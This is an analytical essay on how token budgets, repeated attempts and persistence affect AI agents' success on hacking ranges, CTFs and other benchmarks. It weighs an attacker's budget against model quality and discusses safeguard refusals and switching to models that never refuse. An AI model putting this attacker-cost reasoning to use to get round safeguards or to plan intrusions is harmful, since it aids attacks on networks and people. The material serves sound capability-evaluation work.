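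A verifier also has to be more accurate as the task gets harder. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries, about half the accepted attempts are right. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the verifier accepts about 100 wrong attempts for every right one. To keep the share at one half, it could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong attempts. A CTF's flag easily meets that standard, as does Lean, a proof-checking language that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Tests for ordinary software are less reliable. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and in CodeContests the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

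False rejections only lower p. A verifier that rejects half of all correct attempts doubles the number of attempts an operator needs. False acceptances do more harm because further attempts produce more of them. The second premise therefore depends on the first, since without a good check, more attempts leave an attacker with more results to sort and the added expense of sorting them.

### What repeated attempts can show about the second premise

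If a model has any chance p of succeeding on each independent attempt, enough attempts will almost certainly produce a success, and a reliable verifier will identify it. The open question is how many hazardous tasks have a p high enough to make the attempts worth paying for. Repeated attempts are a good way to find out, if the evaluator reports the results for each task. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, many problems that a model nearly always failed had a p between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so a failed first attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

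Repeated failures can't show that p is zero. After 10,000 failures, p could still be one in 100,000, and a model with that p is safe only from people who can't make 300,000 attempts. But an operator still learns something from every failure. On the second imaginary benchmark, where half the tasks are impossible, the first attempt at a new task has a 1% chance of succeeding. After 100 failures, there is only a 12% chance that the task is solvable, and the chance that the next attempt works has dropped to 0.23%. The operator's expected return from another attempt falls even though the task's p hasn't changed, so an attacker with many possible targets would do better to move on to a new one.

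Similarly, antirez says that repeated runs on the same code stop producing anything new. A pass@k curve that levels off below 100% would support him for that model, at that temperature and with that limit on the length of each attempt. It would not show that a larger budget is useless, because independent attempts use a budget inefficiently, each starting from nothing and repeating the mistakes of the last. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts separate and expected that letting a model see its earlier failures would help. AISI has since tested this more directly by comparing one long run with ten short ones. An agent that can learn from a failed attempt has a different p on the next one, so the formula no longer applies.

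## Long runs and the ability to keep going

Within one long run, an agent can build on its earlier failures. In a hacking exercise, it might list the machines it can reach, pick a likely weakness and test it. If the test fails, the agent reads the error message and decides whether it made a small mistake or chose the wrong approach. When its context window fills, it continues from a summary of its own work. But the agent may keep trying to fix an approach that cannot work, or leave a detail out of its summary that it will need later. Agents can also repeat themselves, so McFadyen and colleagues had a second model end any run that gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

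To see how much it helps to continue, suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has a 50% chance of success each time it tries a step, and it knows at once when it has failed. If it can retry the failed step, each step takes two tries on average and the task takes 20. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs ten successes in a row. Let E(n) be the average number of tries needed for n in a row. The agent must first get n − 1 in a row and then try once more, and half the time that last try fails and it has to start again. This gives

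E(n) = 2 × (E(n − 1) + 1)

which is 2 for one step, 6 for two, 14 for three and 2,046 for ten. The table shows how the average changes with the chance of success at each step.

| Chance of success per try | Restart after any failure | Restart, but save progress after step five | Retry the failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,046 | 124 | 20 |
| 70% | 115 | 33 | 14 |
| 90% | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| 99% | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 |

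Saving progress once during a task brings most of the benefit of being able to resume, so an agent with an imperfect memory can still do far better than one with none. The ability to resume matters little to a model that rarely fails, unless the task is very long. Over 1,000 steps, a model with a 99% chance of success at each step needs about 1,010 step attempts if it can resume from the step that failed, and 2.3 million if it has to restart the task.

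The agent also has to notice its mistakes. If it learns only at the end of the ten steps that something went wrong, it needs 1,024 complete runs on average, or 10,240 steps. If the saved work contains an error the agent has missed, resuming is worse than starting over, because everything it builds on that error is wasted.

Some agents reach a point where starting again would work better than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) used Elo ratings, like those that rank chess players, to track the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended tasks as they used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed, and eventually did worse than independent attempts. Human contestants in past competitions improved at an increasing rate. The paper uses the point where an agent's progress slows to decide how to divide a budget among several sessions.

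### A half-life for agents

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. The agent may take much less time or much more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

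Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task would fail at a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. The answer that Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed is that the agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the work would take a person. Its chance of success then falls as a radioactive sample decays:

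S = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is how long the task takes a human and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. A task it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as one it completes half the time, and a task it completes 99% of the time should be about a seventieth as long. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error.

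One would expect a constant risk of failure if a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole. Ord therefore took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant risk would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. However, people differ in ability, and an average over people with different half-lives falls more slowly than any one person's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in repeated attempts, where averaging over problems turned a fast decline into a slow one.

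Ord fitted a half-life curve to the data on each of six agents. Overall, it matched the data about as well as METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by a fixed factor. Ord called for a formal statistical comparison of the two. The curves nearly agree on short tasks, but they differ greatly on long ones if METR's is set to match the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

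| Length of task | Half-life curve | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |

The difference matters to anyone who can make many attempts. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 independent attempts if the half-life curve is right, but about 32 if METR's curve is right.

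The best recent analysis of METR's data supports part of Ord's model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, but did not test the exponential curve itself. It found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where tasks at the top of the range were hardly more difficult than those at the bottom. Ord's model fits badly in that range, because under it an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only about 21% of 30-minute ones. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, and for 29% of the tasks it was an expert's estimate.

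Nguyen and Fithian also found that one number per AI model was enough to describe most of the differences between models. They compared two fits of how the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, one with the same rate of decline for every model and one with a separate rate for each. The shared-rate fit better predicted held-out results on 11 of 12 measures. This supports Ord's suggestion that one half-life can characterise an agent, even though his curve has the wrong shape for some tasks.

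Newer models are harder to test against either curve because METR has had too few long tasks. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

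These horizons come mainly from tasks that a program can score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent that can work for a week on software may therefore be much less useful for a week of work that requires judgement.

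### How many tokens a longer task needs

An agent capable of long tasks still needs a large enough token budget to finish them. In July 2026, AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's CTFs, with models released between March 2023 and April 2026. Even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, longer tasks needed more of them. This suggests that much of the token use on long tasks is necessary rather than wasted.

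AISI describes the relationship between the time a task takes a human and the tokens it takes a model as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not say which quantity is raised to that power. If it is human time, doubling a task's length at most doubles the tokens. Tokens grow faster than that in AISI's examples, where a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.7.

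The examples make more sense if human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0. Tokens then grow as human time to the power 1.0 to 1.4, so doubling a task's length multiplies the tokens by 2 to 2.7. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, then at the top of that range an hour-long task takes about 1.7 million and a 40-hour week about 340 million, which is still short of billions. At the bottom, the week takes only 12 million. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so the exact rate is uncertain.

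One likely reason for such growth is that agents reread their context at every turn. If nothing shortens the context, twice as many turns can use up to four times as many tokens. AISI's choice of data may also exaggerate the growth. More models complete short tasks, so AISI had more successful runs of those tasks from which to pick one that used unusually few tokens.

The comparison leaves out tasks that no agent completed, so it shows what success costs but cannot show that a larger budget would solve the rest. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons an operator may use more tokens. The agent may be doing a larger job, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or it may be using more compute on a job of the same size. Higher spending is evidence of heavier search only in the second case.

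Token budgets also affect time-horizon estimates, because a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about two hours to about 14. For one recent model, the same change increased it from about 40 minutes to about four hours. In both cases, 20 times the budget gave six or seven times the horizon, which again suggests that the number of tokens needed grows faster than task length.

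The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon doubled every eight months at the small budget, it would double every five months at the large one. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so testing at the small budget understated their lead.

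The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, so the estimate exceeds the length of any task in the suite at that time. Only six tasks would take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that budget. The two-hour estimate could still be right if the leading models often failed on shorter tasks, but then the time a human needs would be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for these models.

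### The Last Ones and MirrorCode

A single task with many stages gives a clearer view of a long run. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, starts with exploring the network and ends with taking it over completely. In July, AISI reported that no model had completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with the common cap of 2.5 million would have recorded only failures.

The models faced other obstacles besides budget. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same number of attempts and the same budget.

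AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Ord's model gives a rough way to read the first result. If every step carries the same risk of ending the run, a 30% chance of completing all 32 steps means about a 96% chance of getting past each one. The average run would then complete about 18 steps. Mythos Preview's average of 22 is fairly close, but ten runs are too few to say much about the pattern, and the steps differ in difficulty. A model can also fail without a fatal mistake if it uses up its budget on a step it cannot get past.

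McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this in their curves for five models on The Last Ones. Three were still making progress near the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, which the researchers attribute to a lack of capability. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also levelled off, at a high score but short of the full 32 steps. AISI had seen no levelling with the earlier checkpoint, and Breunig's comparison with proof of work relied on that result. The later curves suggest that returns can diminish within budgets a well-funded attacker could afford, even for the best model tested.

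The range also makes persistence easier than it would be in a real intrusion. AISI gives the agent access to the network at the start. There are no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so retrying a failed step usually only uses more tokens. On a defended network, a failure could end the operation and force the attacker to start over, but this test can't measure how often that would happen.

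Runs are even longer on MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI in which a model must rebuild an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost about $1,000 at the price Heelan gave for Claude Opus 4.5 and $125,000 at Breunig's figure for Mythos Preview.

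The task suits a long run because the agent can check its copy against the original program. It can often fix one difference without losing the rest of its work, like the agent that needs only 20 tries. Both the budget and the newer model seem to have been necessary, since earlier models could not get as far.

### Gains beyond the training budget

Developers can train a model to use long runs well, but they cannot make every training task as long as the work people will later want from it. It therefore matters whether the skill carries over to runs longer than those in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for improvement that continues when a model uses more compute per task than it did in training.

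Suppose a developer trains a model on problems that each allow at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Without compute extrapolation, the model improves with more tokens only up to about 100,000, whereas a model capable of it keeps improving with a million or even a billion. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked this ability, and that developers began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields.

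A few unusually long training tasks should not count for much, because the model would learn little from them. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond it:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times N and then levels off, its ceiling is 20.
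- The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier part of the curve would predict. Suppose a model scores 50% at N, and its curve up to that point predicts 60% at ten times N. If it actually scores 55%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means that extra compute adds nothing.

If f is the curve fitted up to N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p for which the actual score equals f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)). Tillman expects p to fall as C gets further from N. The ceiling could be anything from a small multiple to a million or more, and it is probably higher in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where an agent can recognise small signs of progress. He also expects better management of context and teams of agents to raise both the slope and the ceiling.

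Outsiders can rarely measure either number, because developers do not publish how much compute they used per training task. The curves for The Last Ones show that several models kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but they don't show what N was. If the models' training included runs that long, the results can be explained without compute extrapolation.

If gains stop at N, a developer that knows N can test up to that point and be fairly confident about larger budgets. If gains continue, an attacker with a larger budget could get results from a released model that nobody saw during training or testing. The slope could help the developer predict those results, but only if it stays stable beyond the largest budget the developer can test.

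### Is persistence just part of a better model?

If models learn to stay productive over long runs, someone on antirez's side can object that persistence and intelligence are not competing explanations of danger. A model trained to notice errors, keep good notes and recognize when to abandon an approach gets more from a large budget because it is a better model. On this view, persistence is part of what makes the model better, just as endurance is part of a marathon runner's fitness.

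AISI's results give this objection a good deal of support. With the same limit of 100 million tokens, the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer one in six. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the older one had failed to complete. Sonnet 4.5 did not make comparable progress with the same budget. Ord's model also supports the objection, because the half-life is a property of the agent and lengthened as developers released better models.

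The restart example shows why the two qualities are still worth separating. Both agents have a 50% chance at each step, so they are equally good at choosing what to do next, but one needs about 100 times as many tries as the other. An operator can close some of that gap without changing the model's weights by adding software that saves progress and restores it after a failure. AISI says its time-horizon tests used a simple scaffold and so understate what models could do with a stronger one. Such software would not help a model get past a step it has no chance of getting right.

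It is less clear whether real models differ in persistence separately from their other abilities. If some models were much better at long tasks than their results on short tasks suggest, the odds of success should fall with task length at a different rate for each model. Nguyen and Fithian's use of one rate for all models works well, which suggests that persistence and other abilities have mostly improved together on METR's tasks. This is only weak evidence against persistence being a separate trait, because longer tasks are often harder in other ways, and each model's rate is hard to estimate from so few long tasks. A better test would take models that do equally well on single steps and compare how far each gets through a chain of those steps.

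Better models supply much of the persistence, so the objection refutes the claim that persistence matters instead of better models, but it doesn't refute Heelan's claim about budgets. The operator chooses the budget after the developer has trained the model, and has more reason to pay for long runs if the model has learned to use them well. If developers keep improving this skill, each new model will make an attacker's budget matter more.

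## What more budget buys and what a better model buys

An attacker who wants more from AI can spend more on each task or switch to a better model. Several teams published experiments in 2026 that changed one of these and kept the other fixed. The experiments bear on two premises of the budget argument: that a model's success keeps rising with budget, and that this gain matters more than the gain from a better model.

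### Fifty million tokens per attempt

In the March study by AISI and Irregular, each organisation tested models on its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a test capped at 10 million would have suggested that they couldn't solve those tasks.

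In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many. Each AISI run at the 50-million limit cost less than $60, so at the same prices an attempt with 2.4 billion tokens would cost less than $3,000.

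Irregular proposed measuring the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. When each run has a very small budget, almost none succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless lead. Both organisations found this pattern on difficult tasks. An attacker who will accept any victim should therefore abandon each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start another.

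The steady rise in the average success rate with the logarithm of tokens comes from averaging over tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between successful runs on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on a single task therefore stays near zero until the budget approaches a certain size, then climbs quickly and levels off. Suppose that one task typically needs a million tokens, the next two million and the next four million. Each doubling of the budget brings one more task within reach, so the average rises by the same amount each time, although no single task behaves that way. For an attacker with one particular target, doubling the budget could therefore raise the chance of success sharply or barely change it.

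### The same test outside hacking

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks from software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six had the same budgets and the same simple scaffold.

Each model made five runs at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned after each answer whether it was right, and the run ended when it was. In the other, it received the same neutral acknowledgement whatever it submitted. A run could include up to 999 answers, and it counted as a success if any of them was correct. (HealthBench, the medical benchmark, gives partial credit, so there the best answer counted.)

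The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the highest in common use to the highest tested. The last column divides that rise by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, so the benchmarks are easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
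| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

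The gains in points understate how much budget matters on TerminalBench, a software benchmark. Software gained far fewer points than mathematics and exam questions, but TerminalBench's usual budget was already large and the experiment raised it by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench improved almost as fast as FrontierMath. AISI's summary of the research likewise reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

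HealthBench is an exception. Models given more than 600 times the usual budget gained almost nothing on it. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps little when an agent cannot check its answers the way it can check code by running it or an exploit by testing it. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, or that the small model grading the answers may not have detected improvements.

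The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks. The test had only 12 problems, so each was worth about eight points, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. The gains also varied between models, with a spread of about 11 points around the average.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 CTFs, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit, as were all six models on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before the limit when they had no feedback. The evidence that success keeps rising with budget is therefore strongest on CTFs, the benchmark here that most resembles hazardous work.

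### Running out of ideas before tokens

In all of these CTF runs, the model learned whether it had succeeded. That is realistic for writing exploits offline, but less so for working inside somebody else's network.

The value of feedback varied on the other benchmarks. Submitting further answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told which answers were wrong, and 9.3 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions so that a model could not try each option until one was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the remaining three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

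Without feedback, a model might find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer from these runs, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. An operator who cannot recognise the right answer therefore gets less from a long run than the main results suggest.

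How the runs ended is some of the best evidence for antirez's view that a model runs out of ideas. The table covers the runs with feedback.

| Benchmark | Found the right answer | Kept repeating an answer | Used up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

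On SWE-Bench Pro, about 100 runs ended in repetition for every one that ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could have prevented very few of the failures. TerminalBench had the most runs that ran out of budget, which fits with its scores still rising at the budget limit.

Repetition does not prove that a model has nothing left to try. The scaffold only gave the model the option of considering a different approach, and it might have produced more ideas if the scaffold had required one. A second model judged whether answers were equivalent, and it may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

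### One long run or ten short ones

Restarting a model is another way to get it unstuck. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten independent runs that each used a tenth of it. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one of them found the answer.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs became better |
|---|---|---|---|
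| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the three where the model uses tools and builds on earlier steps, splitting the budget helped only when it was large enough for each short run to make real progress.

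Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run on FrontierMath, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. These models seem to recover better within a run, so they had less need to start again.

Dividing a token budget among a few sessions may work better than using it all in one long session or splitting it among many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, agents had 100 million tokens for a puzzle about packing shapes together. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the three-session result would win about 82% of comparisons with the single session and 89% with the ten. Two operators with the same model and budget can therefore get different results, so a test that allows only one way of dividing the tokens may understate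 what the model can do.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model may score higher because it solves tasks its predecessors could not, because it needs fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Requiring two rules out a single lucky success.
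- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model uses to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.

They then estimated how each one changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the difference these estimates imply between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. The models' release dates span about a year for the CTFs and ten months for the other benchmarks.

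| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| CTFs | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

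Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and on the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench it improved most on the harder tasks. This counts against the strong conclusion that insight hardly matters, because old and new models with the same very large budget should then solve much the same tasks. On the CTFs, where each model had 50 million tokens, the newest was far more likely to solve a typical task at all.

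All ten models were still improving at the token limit, so the old ones must have been able to solve some of the remaining tasks with more tokens. But newer models' more efficient use of tokens probably explains only a small part of the difference. On the 27 CTFs that every model could solve, the newest used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, which is like having 2.5 times the budget. AISI found that 8% of tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, which suggests that each doubling of the budget in that range brings another 3% or 4% of the tasks within reach. A factor of 2.5 would then account for about five of the 49 points. This estimate is rough, because the 27 shared tasks are easy ones and newer models may save more tokens on hard ones.

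On the CTFs, the gap between models widened as the budget grew, whereas the weak form of the claim predicts that it will shrink. Once they had begun to solve tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, and the ranking by gain almost exactly matched the ranking by release date. The same tendency was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and the other three benchmarks showed little or none.

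The older models may have had too little insight to solve the hardest CTFs. But if each new model has enough to solve tasks that the previous one couldn't, insight still determines which tasks an attacker can solve by spending more money.

AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An attacker with access to several models could therefore benefit from trying an older one after the newest has failed.

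### A cheaper model that keeps trying

The best evidence for persistence comes from a comparison of current rival models. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models with the same basic scaffold and measured their budgets in dollars. The hacking test was Cybench, a set of 39 CTFs from four competitions. Each model attempted every challenge three times and could usually spend up to $2.10 per attempt.

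| Model | Success rate | Tool calls per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 21 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 145 | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 24 | $3.18 |

DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model from China, made seven times as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and scored within eight points of it, at a similar cost per success. Most models found nearly all their solutions within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek was still finding more after 800. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that in hacking, taking more actions can make up for lower-quality ones.

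Extra spending only partly substituted for a better model. Kassianik and colleagues calculated that if each run had stopped at $0.80, GPT-5.5 would still have solved 91.5% of the challenges, more than DeepSeek's model solved with $2.10. On a defended network, the extra calls would also increase the risk of detection.

Under a dollar limit, a model's score depends partly on token prices. Opus 4.8 made about as few calls as GPT-5.5, but its tokens cost more. In an earlier run, its score also rose the most with a larger budget, from 55.6% at $0.80 to 74.4% at $2.10. Lower prices would have raised its score at the $0.80 limit without any change to the model.

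High token use does not always mean useful persistence either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model used up its 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit to five million brought a negligible improvement.

Refusals can reverse the ranking of old and new models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts and scored zero, which shows only that its safeguards worked. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. Later in July, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. DeepSeek's model never refused. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards on the best models may do better with a weaker model that keeps trying, even if the best models would score higher without them.

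### Attack and defence

Kassianik and colleagues also tested whether extra budget helps defenders. They used Boss of the SOC, a public exercise from the software company Splunk, in which an analyst searches recorded computer logs to work out how intruders defaced a website and infected a company with ransomware. The exercise has 31 scored questions. A wrong answer reveals a hint, and a correct answer after a hint earns fewer points.

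Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.9 to 6.9 points. Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls over the whole exercise, compared with 4,938 for DeepSeek v4 Flash at the higher budget. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that an investigator needs to choose searches well and check the answers. In hacking, an agent often spends extra budget recovering from a false start, whereas in an investigation it often spends it on more searches after it has already missed the important piece of evidence.

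This is probably partly right, since a hacking agent that finds a flag can usually recognise it, while a plausible but wrong reading of a log may look just like the right one. But the doubled budget is weak evidence for it, because DeepSeek's model did not spend more when its limit doubled. It spent $43.50 in total at the lower limit and $39.29 at the higher one. A separate limit of 250 messages also stopped 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher budget, up from eight at the lower one.

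The other models do not show a simple divide between attack and defence either. The table shows how many points each model gained when its limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10.

| Model | Hacking | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.5 gained more in defence, partly because it had already solved nearly all the hacking challenges at the lower limit. Opus 4.8 had less room to improve in defence, where it already had 91.3% of the points at $0.80. Much of the apparent difference between attack and defence may therefore depend on how much each model had left to gain.

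Some models had probably also been trained on solutions to the exercise, which dates from 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues removed all the tools and showed only the questions, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. A model that has memorized answers needs fewer searches, which can be mistaken for insight. Cybench is public too, so memorization could also explain some of GPT-5.5's efficiency there.

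Sol's defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between two sets of runs in July, a much larger change than DeepSeek's model showed when its budget doubled. The account verification came between the two sets, but the provider's systems may also have changed. Small differences between models or budgets in these tests therefore deserve little weight.

### Which matters more

For hacking, the evidence supports the premise that success keeps rising with budget, at least up to 50 million tokens on CTFs. The rise is logarithmic, so each gain of the same size takes several times as many tokens as the last. Continued gains also depend on the agent having approaches left to try and some way to check them. The HealthBench results and the many runs that ended in repetition show that progress can stop quickly without these.

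The premise that budget matters more than a better model is much weaker when the models are a year or more apart. On The Last Ones, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (released August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). That is nearly a sixfold increase, far more than the gain from the larger budget. Outside hacking, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget.

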